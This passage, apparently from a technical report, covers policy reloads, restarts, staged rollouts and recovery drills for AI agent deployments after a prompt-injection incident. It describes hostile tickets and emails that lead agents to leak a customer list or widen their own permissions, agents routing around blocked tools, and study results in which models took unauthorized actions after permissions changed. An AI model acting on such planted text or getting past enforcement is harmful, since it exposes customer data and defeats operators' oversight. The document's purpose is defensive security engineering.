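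These results depend on a service that can check authority and make the change in one indivisible step. An operator can build that into an internal database or deployment system but not into someone else's mail server. When the approval system and the service are separate, Santos-Grueiro has the approval system issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. If reservations last five seconds, no action can start under the old policy more than five seconds after the approval system stops issuing reservations under it.

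Some of these races come from the agent's own plan, for example when it checks who can read a folder in one call and saves a confidential file there in the next. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes merging such pairs into a single tool that performs both steps back to back, so the agent can't spend ten seconds reasoning between them. The method relies on a language model to identify the risky pairs in advance, so it will miss some.

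Rechecking doesn't help if the agent can reach the service by another route. The *CONTINUITY* prototype includes a fault that bypasses the checking component and lets the action through immediately, even though every cryptographic check on the normal route still works. The operator should therefore test whether an agent can still send data out by any means, including the shell and the browser, not just whether the gateway refuses the `email.send` tool.

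### What a reload leaves untouched

Reloading a policy changes the enforcement point's later decisions, but not the state that agents and services built up under the old policy.

| What remains | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cached approvals | "Always allow" choices may override or bypass the new rule | Delete them, or have the gateway recheck them |
| Issued tokens | The service that accepts a token doesn't consult the gateway's policy | Revoke them at the service |
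| Running sub-agents | A rule against starting sub-agents doesn't stop existing ones | List them from the log and stop them individually |
| Open connections | The gateway may have checked only the opening request | Close them |
| Text in the model's context | Hostile instructions and outdated permissions stay in the prompt | Start a new session |
| Sandbox limits | The operating system applied them when the sandbox started | Create a new sandbox |

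Approvals can remain in force unnoticed after a policy reload. In OpenClaw, changing how long approvals last affects only new grants, so shortening the limit to five minutes does not change when an approval granted an hour ago expires. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, an operator can approve a blocked destination while the agent is running, and OpenShell merges the approval into the policy as a permanent revision. For larger edits, the recommended procedure is to download the current policy, change it and upload the result. An approval granted by mistake during the incident will therefore carry over into the corrected policy unless someone removes it.

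A new policy can similarly fail to apply to sub-agents that are already running. PRISM runs its risk check on a sub-agent only when the sub-agent starts. A sub-agent may also be running on another machine with its own copy of the policy, which has to be reloaded separately.

In OpenShell, how a policy reload affects open connections depends on what the enforcement point can read. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, when a reload changes the rules for inspected web traffic, OpenShell closes reusable connections before forwarding another request, so the next request is checked against the new rules. It doesn't interrupt raw streams that are already open, such as WebSockets, which carry messages in both directions over one long-lived connection. An agent that opened a WebSocket before the reload could keep sending the customer list through it, so the operator has to end the process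 that holds the connection.

#### Telling the agents about the change

The model's context may contain a description of the old rules as well as the attacker's text. An agent that still has "you may email suppliers" in its instructions will keep trying to email them, and may look for another way to reach them when the gateway blocks the emails.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that it helps to notify agents when their permissions change. He gave five models tasks in which permission changed partway through, with the authorization rule stated in the prompt. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and a smaller share of those by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models usually finished their tasks by taking unauthorized actions, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

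The gateway can add such a notice to each running session when it loads a policy. The notice should state what the agent can do instead. In the OpenHands tests, GPT, Fable and Sonnet responded to 11 of 12 unannounced refusals by publishing to a separate test environment that the instructions named as a permitted fallback. A notice can't replace enforcement, though, because a hostile page can contain a fake notice in the same format.

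### Four reload designs compared

| Design | How a new policy arrives | Protection against forged or old policies | If the new policy is faulty | Calls in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent | Polling or long polling | Optional signature; no documented order check | Keeps the old bundle and reports the failure | Left to the software that asked for the decision |
| PRISM's proxy | Local file, with edits through a dashboard | Dashboard tracks revisions; no signature described | Not described | Not described |
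| OpenClaw's configuration | File watch, or a write through the gateway | Checks the format; no signature described | Keeps the last working configuration | Finish, stop or recheck, depending on the setting |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Command from the operator | Numbered and hashed revisions; no signature described | Marks the revision as failed | Closes inspected web connections; raw streams continue |

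OPA has the strongest protection for the policy file, but it only returns decisions when queried. If a gateway queries OPA about an email at 14:06:50 and stores the decision, reloading OPA won't change what the gateway does at 14:07:31. The gateway's developers have to make it query OPA again.

PRISM enforces policy at two points, which complicates a reload. The `reloadPolicy()` function that Li timed belongs to the proxy, while the plugin inside the gateway has its own settings for protected paths, permitted commands and trusted domains. An operator who reloads only the proxy leaves the plugin's part of the policy unchanged. The dashboard's revision-aware updates should at least help when two operators edit the same policy at once.

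Changing the plugin's settings also triggers OpenClaw's own reload process, which by default replaces the plugin after its current work has finished. If that work doesn't finish in time, OpenClaw keeps the old plugin and tries again once the work ends. This avoids interrupting a task, but it's the wrong behaviour during an incident, because a harmful run that never ends could delay the rule meant to stop it. The operator should stop the run first. They can compare `appliedConfigHash` with the hash of the saved file to see whether a change is still waiting.

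Operators can replace OpenShell's network rules while a sandbox is running. Limits on files, system calls and the agent's user account are fixed for the life of the sandbox, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says that changing them requires a new sandbox. The customization guide says the same, but a later passage in that guide suggests using the `policy set` command to update the fixed sections. An operator shouldn't rely on that passage without testing it.

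Its commands are well suited to emergency changes. Several edits in one command succeed or fail together, and if two operators submit batches at the same time, the resulting policy can't contain only part of each. With the `--wait` option, the command returns 0 when the sandbox has loaded the policy, 1 when validation fails and 124 when it times out. The policy may still load after a timeout, so the operator should check the list of revisions before trying again.

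A rule may load successfully and still not block anything. For web traffic that OpenShell inspects, the default setting, `audit`, logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. An emergency ban on uploads would load without an error and appear in the log, but the uploads would continue. The operator has to set `enforcement: enforce`, then send a harmless request that the new rule should refuse. This test is worth running after a reload in any system.

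Omega, designed by Bodea and colleagues, avoids reloading policy in the middle of a task. The user submits a policy with each task, and the log links every output to the policy it was produced under, so an investigator never has to work out which version applied. But the interface listed in the paper has no call to change a running task's policy or cancel the task, so a corrective rule would reach only later tasks. That delay is acceptable when a task lasts a minute, but not when an agent runs for days.

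### Policies that change during a task

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a security layer that can update an agent's policy after every tool result, far more often than an operator would. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, allowing only the tool calls the task seems to need, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from Alice's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for both. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. But one of the emails contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the model might then propose adding `send_email`.

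Progent doesn't rely on the model to resist. It passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver looks for a call that the new policy $P'$ allows and the current policy $P$ doesn't. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, so a hostile email can't add `send_email` to the policy unnoticed. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

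The overview defines an expansion as a policy that allows a strictly larger set of calls, and treats every other change as a narrowing. Read literally, this would misclassify a change that removes one permission and adds another as a narrowing, even though neither set of allowed calls contains the other. The formula above handles that case correctly, so it is the better choice for similar checks.

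Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The guarantee depends on the approver making good decisions. One setting approves every expansion automatically, which removes all protection against a misled model.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent's updates for relying on careful prompting and recommends a second, isolated model to judge them. The solver resolves most of this objection because it doesn't process the hostile text. But it doesn't address narrowing, so an attacker could still get the model to remove tools that the task needs.

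The distinction between narrowing and expanding a policy is useful for incident response even when no model writes the rules. Replacing version 41 with the emergency ban narrows the policy, so an operator could let one on-call engineer load it immediately. A mistaken ban would block legitimate email, but it won't leak a customer list. Replacing the ban with the data rule expands the policy, since it allows email again, so the operator could require a second signature.

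In a Progent deployment, the data rule belongs among the generic policies, which apply to every task. If the operator added it only to the current task's policy, the model would write the next task's policy without it.

### Reload or restart

A restart can clear what a reload can't, but the word covers several different actions.

| Action | What it clears | What survives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
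| Reload the policy | The old rules | Context, approvals, open streams, fixed limits | Nothing the agents hold |
| End the session and start a new one | That session's context | Saved memory, files, issued tokens | The unfinished task |
| Restart the gateway | Its memory and connections | Transcripts and memory on disk | Unsent log records and the log head in memory |
| Destroy and recreate the sandbox | Fixed limits, approved destinations, processes | Copies and changes in outside services | Files and evidence inside it |

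Restarting the gateway doesn't clean a contaminated conversation if the gateway reloads the same transcript from disk. The operator has to start a new session and keep the agent from retrieving poisoned memory. Similarly, destinations that an operator has approved in OpenShell stay approved after a sandbox restart, until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one.

A restart can remove protection. PRISM can save its risk scores and restore them when the gateway starts, but only if the operator configures it to. Otherwise, a session that had lost access to high-risk tools could resume with a risk score of zero while the same hostile text remains in its transcript.

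Reloading is the right choice when the operator still trusts the enforcement point, a rule can describe the harmful action, and most agents have had no contact with the attack. If forty agents share a gateway and one has read a hostile ticket, restarting all forty would discard a lot of work to clean one agent's context. It would also interrupt payments and other actions, and someone would then have to check by hand whether they had gone through.

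A restart is necessary when the harm comes from something a reload doesn't affect, such as hostile instructions in the agent's context, an open stream or a file permission set when the sandbox was created. It is also necessary when the operator no longer trusts the gateway process, since an intruder who controls it could report a successful reload and ignore the new rules. In that case, the operator should rebuild the machine from a clean source, because restarting from the same files may run the intruder's code again.

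Many incidents call for both, with the reload first. The emergency ban takes effect while the agents are still running, which gives staff time to save evidence before they stop anything. A hasty restart can destroy that evidence, as container resets did at OpenAI in July. For the support agent, the sequence would be:

1. Load version 42 and confirm with a test call that the gateway refuses outbound email.
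2. Search the log for every session that read the hostile ticket, and pause those sessions.
3. Copy their transcripts, the sandbox's files and, if possible, the memory of the running processes. Send any waiting log records off the machine and anchor the log head.
4. List the calls that have started but have no result.
5. End the paused sessions, revoke their tokens and start new ones without the contaminated memory.
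6. Load version 43 once its approvers have signed it.

An accidental restart can cut this sequence short in OpenClaw. In its default mode, OpenClaw restarts the gateway automatically when certain settings change, including any setting without a specific reload rule. An operator who expects a hot reload could therefore lose the evidence in memory. The safest course is to look up the setting in OpenClaw's table of reloadable fields before changing it, and to save the evidence first if there is any doubt.

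A restarted system may also load a different policy from the one that was running. According to OpenClaw, its running gateway ignores an invalid configuration and keeps the last working version, but the gateway refuses to start if it finds the same file at startup. The mistake can go unnoticed for weeks until an unrelated restart. OPA can start from a bundle saved on disk when it can't reach its server. If the operator rebuilds the machine from an old image, that bundle could be version 41, and the agents would return to service under the policy that allowed the incident. The gateway should therefore compare the policy's number and fingerprint with the expected ones before it accepts any work.

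## Rolling out the change and returning to service

Suppose the company runs 200 support agents behind 20 gateways. The atomic swap prevents each gateway from using a half-loaded policy, but it doesn't help if the policy itself is wrong. Sending a new policy to all 20 gateways at once stops harm fastest, but it also exposes all 200 agents to any mistake in the policy.

### Two outages from fast global changes

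Two outages in 2025 began when a company sent faulty data to its whole network at once. Neither involved AI agents.

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check that each request is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May 2025, Google began adding a new quota check, one region at a time. The rollout revealed no problem because the new code ran only when a policy called for it, and no policy did yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world. This account comes from Google, and its customer Ventrata reprinted it in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

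Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new check had an off switch, which they finished using to disable it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting programs overloaded the database they all depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

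Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It scores requests on how likely they are to come from bots, using a settings file that it rebuilds every five minutes and sends to all its machines. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded the 200-entry limit in the software that read it, and the software failed, according to Cloudflare (2025).

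Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. Staff stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had an older, working file in place everywhere by 14:30, which restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06.

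Each company staged only part of its change. Google staged the code but not the policy that activated it, and Cloudflare staged the database permissions but not the file that depended on them. An operator could make the same mistake by testing new gateway software on one machine and later sending the first policy that uses the new features to every gateway at once.

### Which changes can go out at once

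Suppose the operator rolls out a policy to 10 agents, then 50, then all 200, at half-hour intervals. If the policy is the emergency ban (version 42), 190 agents can still email the customer list during the first half-hour and 150 during the second. That adds up to 170 agent-hours of exposure, which an immediate rollout would avoid.

The data rule (version 43) can instead go out in stages, because the ban already protects the agents waiting for it and delay only makes some replies late. If the rule has a gap that staff notice after half an hour, a first stage of 10 agents limits the exposure to 5 agent-hours, compared with 100 agent-hours if all 200 agents received the rule at once.

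This suggests, as a working rule, that changes that only remove authority can usually go out everywhere at once, while changes that grant authority should go out in stages. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* is compatible with this, since it requires stages only for non-emergency rollouts. In *How to Build Software like an SRE*, Willett recommends keeping a limited instant route for turning off a faulty feature or blocking an address in under five minutes. He considers it worth the added risk if staff manage it carefully.

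Whether a change removes authority depends on the policy it replaces. Version 43 grants authority to agents under the ban, but for agents whose current policy lets them send any email, it would only remove authority. The number of lines in the file is not a reliable test, because deleting a "deny" rule grants authority. Progent's test for narrowing gives the right answer in both cases.

### When a ban breaks a vital service

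Turning something off can also cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web framework. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so staff disabled it with a switch that takes effect across the network within seconds. They had used the switch before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule as intended, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it look for the rule's missing result and fail. The failure affected websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted 25 minutes, until staff reversed the change (Cloudflare, 2025).

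The switch shows that software has to work when a feature is off, and that nobody may have tried running it that way. It isn't an exact parallel to a ban on an agent's tool, because it disabled a test and didn't remove anyone's permissions. Protective controls can fail in the same way. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter caused errors across all the Gemini models on Google's cloud for almost two hours, and in customer-service agent products that depend on them (Google Cloud, 2026).

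A ban can also cause harm when it works exactly as written. Suppose one of the company's agents monitors a medicine store and emails the on-call pharmacist when a refrigerator fails. Version 42 denies `email.send` to every agent, so the pharmacist never gets the alert. Another agent might take a database offline for maintenance, and a ban might then remove the tool it needs to bring the database back.

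The working rule therefore needs two precautions. Before any incident, the operator should list the agents that people depend on and prepare a manual substitute or a narrow exception for each, such as a fixed alert to a fixed address. During the incident, the operator should load the ban onto one gateway, make a test call, and then send the ban to the other 19. This takes a minute or two and would catch a crash like Cloudflare's, which began as soon as the change arrived. If a vital service has neither a substitute nor a safe exception, the rule isn't enough, and the operator has to weigh the harm from the agent against the harm from stopping it.

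### If the policy is invalid or unreachable

A gateway may start with a damaged policy file or lose contact with the server that distributes policies. It can then block every call (fail closed), allow calls without checking them (fail open), or keep using the last valid policy, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale".

| Choice | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders | One typing error can stop every agent |
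| Fail open | Reading public web pages | Anyone who can damage the policy file can remove all the rules |
| Last valid policy | Routine updates | After an incident, it may be the policy that allowed the harm |

After its outages, Cloudflare decided to fall back on the last valid configuration wherever possible. If there isn't one, each service fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. In the report that Ventrata reprinted, Google promised to make Service Control fail open. This makes sense for quotas, where a missed check mostly means that some customers use more than their share. It makes less sense for an agent that can read customer files, because an hour of unchecked actions could do more damage than an hour's outage.

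It can also be hard to tell which way a system will fail. In November, Cloudflare's older software kept running despite the bad file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away real visitors.

Falling back to the last valid policy is a poor choice during an emergency. If version 42 arrives damaged, the gateway correctly rejects it and continues under version 41, which allowed the incident. An operator should therefore pause the agents behind any gateway that rejects an emergency policy. Each signed policy could also carry an expiry time, after which the gateway allows only read-only tools. An attacker who blocked the policy server could then keep the old rules in force only until that time. Google advises raising an alert well before data expires, which matters here because a long server outage would otherwise restrict every agent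 to read-only tools.

Google also recommends rejecting valid but implausible input, such as a file that is empty or much smaller than the previous one, until a person approves it. A check for blank fields could have stopped Google's faulty policy in June, and a limit on file growth could have stopped Cloudflare's file in November.

When PRISM's scanner fails, the plugin adds a limited amount to the session's risk score instead of blocking the call outright. However, in Li's tests, the plugin without a working scanner blocked some harmless training examples that only quoted attacks.

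### Who may change the policy

If an agent can change its own policy, instructions on a hostile web page could lead it to do so. Removing the agent's write access to the policy file isn't enough, because a coding agent may still be able to merge changes into the repository that holds the policy, and a browsing agent may have access to a logged-in dashboard. PRISM's dashboard accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but this doesn't stop an agent that runs commands on that machine, so the dashboard's credentials must be stored where the agent can't read them. An agent may still draft a rule, as AIR's agents do, if a person reviews and signs it.

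Dehghantanha (2026) notes in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, that an insider could switch off logging or sandboxing to prepare a later attack. Changes that reduce logging therefore need a second person's approval, just as changes that grant authority do. The approver should see the differences between the two policies and the results of the replay, since a harmful condition is easy to miss in a long file. If an on-call engineer imposes a ban alone, a colleague can review it the next day.

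Besides the two policies' fingerprints, the log entry for each change should record the author, the approver, the reason and a review date. Temporary permissions should end automatically, but a ban shouldn't end automatically on its review date, because the agents would regain authority with nobody watching.

Strict controls can also lock out the people making the repair. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during both outages. Customers also had trouble logging in to the dashboard because its login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed its emergency procedures with more than 200 staff in April 2026. An operator needs a similar emergency route for policy changes, with credentials that no agent can reach and an alert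 whenever someone uses it.

### Confirming that the change took effect

The control server, which distributes policies, may report success when it has only published the file. Even a gateway that has downloaded the file may not have activated it, so Open Policy Agent's *Status* lists separate timestamps for download and activation. The server also can't count a gateway that isn't on its list, such as one an engineer started by hand for a test. The operator should compare that list with an independent one, such as the cloud provider's list of running machines.

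Three checks together give much better evidence:

1. The enforcement point in front of each agent, not the model, reports the fingerprint of the policy it is using.
2. A harmless probe that the policy should refuse is refused. For version 42, a test agent on each gateway tries to email a made-up customer record to an outside mailbox that the company owns. It then tries the upload and file-sharing tools. Staff check that nothing arrived, so they don't have to trust the gateway's own report.
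3. New log records carry the new version and fingerprint.

Each check can catch a fault that the others miss, as in these examples from a rollout of version 42.

| Reported version | Probe | New log records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Refused | All 42 | The policy is in force |
| 41 | Allowed | All 41 | The gateway never loaded the policy |
| 42 | Allowed | All 42 | The rule is wrong, or the gateway only logs violations |
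| 42 | Refused | Some 41, some 42 | A second process still uses the old policy |
| No report | No result | None | The gateway is down or cut off; pause its agents |

A second probe should confirm that a permitted action still works, because a crashed gateway refuses everything. This probe could search the customer list under version 42, or send an ordinary reply to a test customer under version 43.

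One round of checks isn't enough, so the operator should repeat them over several policy updates. During Cloudflare's November outage, a check made after a good file arrived would have passed, but the next file could have brought the fault back. Monitoring also has to run somewhere the change can't break. In June, some Google Cloud customers couldn't see what was happening because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud.

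### Returning authority in stages

Now that the ban is confirmed and version 43 is signed, the agents can start sending email again. The plan below for the 200 agents is one possibility, and its thresholds are invented.

| Stage | Who sends email | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People only; agents write drafts | All 20 gateways pass the three checks under the ban |
| 2 | 10 agents on one gateway, under version 43 | At least 300 emails and one full working day |
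| 3 | 50 agents on five gateways | One full week |
| 4 | All 200 agents | Normal operation |

The figure of 300 is based on a fault that has a 1% chance of affecting each email independently. The chance that it doesn't appear in $n$ emails is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299. One agent that sends 80 emails a day would take almost four days to send 300, while ten would take about nine hours. A full day also covers the busy and quiet hours, and Google suggests running stages in different regions for the same reason.

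These stages are good for finding crashes and wrongly blocked emails, but they provide little evidence that the rule stops attacks, because a week may pass without an attack. That evidence has to come from the replay and deliberate tests.

The operator should decide in advance what will stop the rollout, since the pressure to resume grows once customers are waiting. Before a release, every Cloudflare team has to define how it will measure success and failure, how the rollout will proceed, and what to do if it fails. For the support agents, any of these would be a reason to stop:

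- confidential data reaches someone it doesn't belong to;
- a gateway reports the wrong fingerprint or allows a forbidden probe;
- the policy holds more than 3% of emails, when the replay predicted about 1%;
- the mail provider lists a message that is missing from the agents' log;
- reviewers can't keep up with the held messages.

With 800 emails a day, the replay predicts about eight holds. The 3% limit is 24 holds, far more than chance would explain. Comparing the first ten agents with the others also helps separate the policy's effects from those of an ordinary bad day. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes an automated version for web servers, which tries a configuration on part of the fleet and rejects it if any health measure gets worse.

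If a monitoring program counts refused calls as errors, a burst of refusals during an attack could trigger an automatic rollback of the security rule that is stopping the attack. The program should therefore be able to return agents only to a stricter policy, in this case the emergency ban. With that limit, Google's advice to roll back first and diagnose afterwards is sound.

Restored agents can also overwhelm the services around them. In Google's June outage, the restarting programs lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each program wait longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay so that they don't all retry together. Cloudflare's dashboard had problems again after the main repair because a backlog of login attempts arrived at once. After a power failure at a UK data centre in October 2026, Google Cloud checked the health of its systems and the integrity of stored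 data, then restored traffic gradually.

When agents resume, the people who approve their held messages may be the first to be overloaded. If 200 agents resume together and each has five messages waiting for approval, reviewers face 1,000 requests and may start approving them without reading. Resuming ten agents at a time limits the first batch to 50 requests.

### Allowing legitimate actions that were blocked

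Some legitimate work, like the 23 supplier messages in the replay, will still trigger the new rule. A reviewer can approve each message separately, but if the same supplier needs a customer's delivery address every week, a lasting exception saves time.

PRISM handles such cases through its allow workflow, in which the operator reviews the blocked action in the dashboard, previews the exception and applies it. Li presents this as an explicit alternative to editing policy files by hand. Hand edits are risky during a recovery because someone under pressure may delete a whole rule to get one message through. Li's test suite covers the workflow. Li also plans to measure how long an exception takes to complete but has not published a figure.

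A suitable exception for the supplier would be narrow:

```yaml
# Exception to the data rule
allow: email.send
when: to == "orders@courier.example"
  and fields == ["name", "delivery_address"]
  and customer_count == 1
expires: 2026-11-30
```

A rule allowing all email to the courier's domain would be quicker to write, but it would let an attacker who controlled any mailbox there receive the whole customer list. The limit of one customer per message prevents a bulk transfer even to the right address. The gateway has to work out the fields and the count itself, since a misled agent could label them wrongly.

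An exception grants authority, so it needs a second approver. Before approving it, the operator should replay the six harmful emails and the hand-written variations to make sure none of them now gets through. The reviewer should also check the request against the order system, because the agent's explanation may repeat claims from a hostile message. Once the exception is in force, the agent should resubmit the email as a new call so the gateway checks the current text and recipient.

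In PRISM, a session's risk score can also cause a block, even if the policy already allows the action. Adding an exception could then weaken the rule for every agent without solving the problem. The operator should find out what raised the score. If it was a hostile message, the agent should continue the task in a new session without that text. If it was a scanner failure, the operator should repair the scanner and let the score expire.

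## Measuring how well a deployment recovers

The support agents are sending email again, but the company still doesn't know how well it recovered. The log check might have missed a careful edit, and a few agents might have worked under the old policy longer than anyone noticed. A recovery drill can test for both. The organisers stage an incident, keep their own record of what happened, and compare it with what the responders find and do.

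### PRISM's timings

Li timed two steps of a recovery, verifying the audit log and reloading the policy. The log was synthetic, with 200 entries and an anchor after every 10. The reload covered only PRISM's proxy, which read its rules from one temporary file on the same machine.

| Operation | Average | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the chain | 2.932 ms | 2.483 ms | 4.683 ms | 4.683 ms |
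| Verify the chain and anchors | 5.308 ms | 4.882 ms | 8.846 ms | 8.846 ms |
| Reload the proxy's policy | 0.345 ms | 0.336 ms | 0.574 ms | 0.574 ms |

Li doesn't give the number of runs, but it was probably small, because the 95th percentile equals the maximum in every row. When software picks a percentile from the measured values, this normally happens only with about 20 runs or fewer. *Permission to Retry* (2026), a study of interrupted agent workflows, warns that its own 95th percentile describes only a limited set of test runs, not performance in general. The same caution applies to Li's figures, which show that checking a short log takes milliseconds but give little information about rare slow cases.

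The timings also measure only speed, so a program that accepted every log without checking it would get better timings than PRISM's. Li names a tamper detection rate and "recovery trace quality" among the intended results but reports neither. PRISM's software tests cover chain verification, and Li plans a case study in which someone alters the log and the check finds the break. The 110 hand-written benchmark cases test whether PRISM blocks attacks and lets harmless work through, but no group of cases targets the audit log.

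Other parts of PRISM take far longer than the reload. In Li's benchmark with a live model, the 95th-percentile time for a case under full PRISM was 15.8 seconds, mostly because a local language model had to classify suspicious tool results. An operator who relies on that classification to raise a session's risk score, and so restrict a hijacked agent, should plan for a delay of seconds.

### How often researchers measure recovery

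*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. It labels each work by the operations covered, from writing and retrieving information to deleting it and rolling it back. Retrieval appeared in 269 works and rollback in 27, or about 6%. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took.

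A narrow search is unlikely to explain the low count, because many of the 15 search rounds targeted rollback, deletion and permissions. The count of 27 is still approximate. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and of the 19 works that at least one person marked for rollback, both marked only 11. The count also combines three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer than the total suggests.

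These errors couldn't close the gap between 27 and 269. The finding that no work measured recovery is less certain, since one overlooked paper would disprove it. Ding and colleagues cite *MTTR-A* (2025), which adapts mean time to recovery, a standard reliability measure, to groups of agents. But it measures how quickly the agents correct faulty reasoning, not how well they recover from corrupted data or an attack.

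Software that companies already use shows a similar imbalance. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public evidence on 50 systems for running agents. Among the 38 practical systems, it found that 27 had exercised checkpoint and resume, 15 had exercised rollback, and none had exercised compensation. Of the 12 research systems, six had evaluated rollback and three had evaluated compensation, but 11 had no public report of anyone operating them. Companies may run private drills that a study of public reports would miss.

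Several benchmarks published since July 2026 measure recovery. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests the repair of poisoned memory. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether backups can restore an agent's memory, instructions and configuration. *STAIR* (2026) scores AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. An operator who recovers a deployment by verifying its log and reloading its policy can use measures from all three, but needs further measures for those two steps.

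### A drill with 40 agents

Suppose the company rehearses the customer-list incident in a copy of its system, with invented customers and test mailboxes. Each of the 40 agents has its own enforcement point and makes 3 tool calls a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00:00 | The company backs up the agents' memory |
| 10:00:00 | A hostile ticket misleads one agent, which emails the list to an outside address and saves the instruction in shared memory |
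| 10:07:00 | Responders notice |
| 10:12:00 | They publish a ban on outbound tools |
| 10:12:05 | 38 enforcement points have loaded the ban |
| 10:18:00 | The last two load it, including the misled agent's |
| 13:30:00 | With the memory restored, all agents resume outbound email under the data rule |

Organisations usually set two targets for recovering from an outage. The recovery time objective is the longest interruption they will accept. The recovery point objective is the greatest acceptable age of the restored data at the moment of failure, which limits how much recent work they can lose. The drill's results are

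$$\text{recovery time} = t_{\text{restored}} - t_{\text{interrupted}} = 13{:}30 - 10{:}12 = 3\text{ h }18\text{ min}$$

$$\text{recovery point gap} = t_{\text{damage}} - t_{\text{backup}} = 10{:}00 - 06{:}00 = 4\text{ h}$$

The company would meet both objectives if they were set at four and six hours. But these measures suit a system that stops working, and a hijacked agent keeps running. The recovery time starts at 10:12, when the ban interrupts email, so the 12 minutes in which the agent could leak data count as normal service. If nobody had stopped the agent, the recovery time would have been zero. Ding and colleagues found no work that quantified either objective for agents.

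The recovery point gap can also understate the loss. Restoring the 06:00 backup removes the hostile instruction, along with every legitimate entry that agents saved between 10:00 and the restoration. How much is lost depends on the work. In Chen and colleagues' tests without attacks, the median session changed one memory, instruction or configuration file, but the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files across four kinds of work. The company should therefore count the lost entries as well as the hours.

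The log needs its own recovery point objective, because an outside anchor can't be used to verify records written after it. An objective of one minute would require anchoring the log at least once a minute.

#### Testing the restored system

A successful restore command is weak evidence of recovery. Chen and colleagues separately recorded whether the backup survived, whether the restored files matched the originals byte for byte, whether the system passed a health check, how much legitimate work was lost and how long restoration took. Backups under the agent's own account worked after ordinary corruption but failed when the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach. Backups under a separate account survived both attacks and restored the correct files in eight further tests. The researchers knew which backup was clean in all these tests, but responders in a real incident would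 have to work that out.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) ran 347 recorded tasks on each of five checkpoint-and-restore systems and found that recovery failures were common. A system could restore every saved item correctly and still be unsafe because the relationships between those items had broken. Outside services, unpredictable model output and effects that outlast the rollback were recurring causes. A drill should therefore continue after the restore so that organisers can see whether any agent repeats a payment or follows the hostile instruction again.

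### Time to contain and time to effect

Time to contain runs from the first harmful action until that kind of harm can no longer continue:

$$\text{time to contain} = t_{\text{contained}} - t_{\text{first harm}}$$

Containment takes 18 minutes in the drill, with 7 minutes to notice the problem, 5 to write and publish the ban, and 6 for the ban to reach every agent. Timing each step separately shows where faster work would help, and Xiao and colleagues similarly timed AIR's checks, repairs and rule-writing separately. If the agent had also leaked a password, containment would not be complete until someone revoked the password.

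*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines recovery as a sequence of actions that takes a computer from a harmful state to a safe one. It assumes a perfect detector so that it can study repair alone. A test designed that way would start after detection and leave out the first seven minutes of the drill.

A short time to contain can also reflect hasty decisions. *OpenSec* (2026) gave each AI model 40 simulated security incidents and recorded the step at which it first took a containment action. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, at step 4.1 on average, but took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of them. Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 10.6 on average and made such mistakes in 45% of incidents, but it took no containment action in 37.5%. Newer models may do better on both counts. An operator's drills should likewise record what responders shut down unnecessarily.

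Average drill times need a rule for drills that fail. *STAIR* counts the steps until the responder stops, even if recovery is incomplete, so a responder that gives up early gets a short time. The company should list uncontained drills separately instead of counting the end of the exercise as their containment time.

Time to effect covers only the last part of containment, from publishing the policy at $t_p$ until the slowest agent is bound by it. If agent $i$ is bound from time $t_i$,

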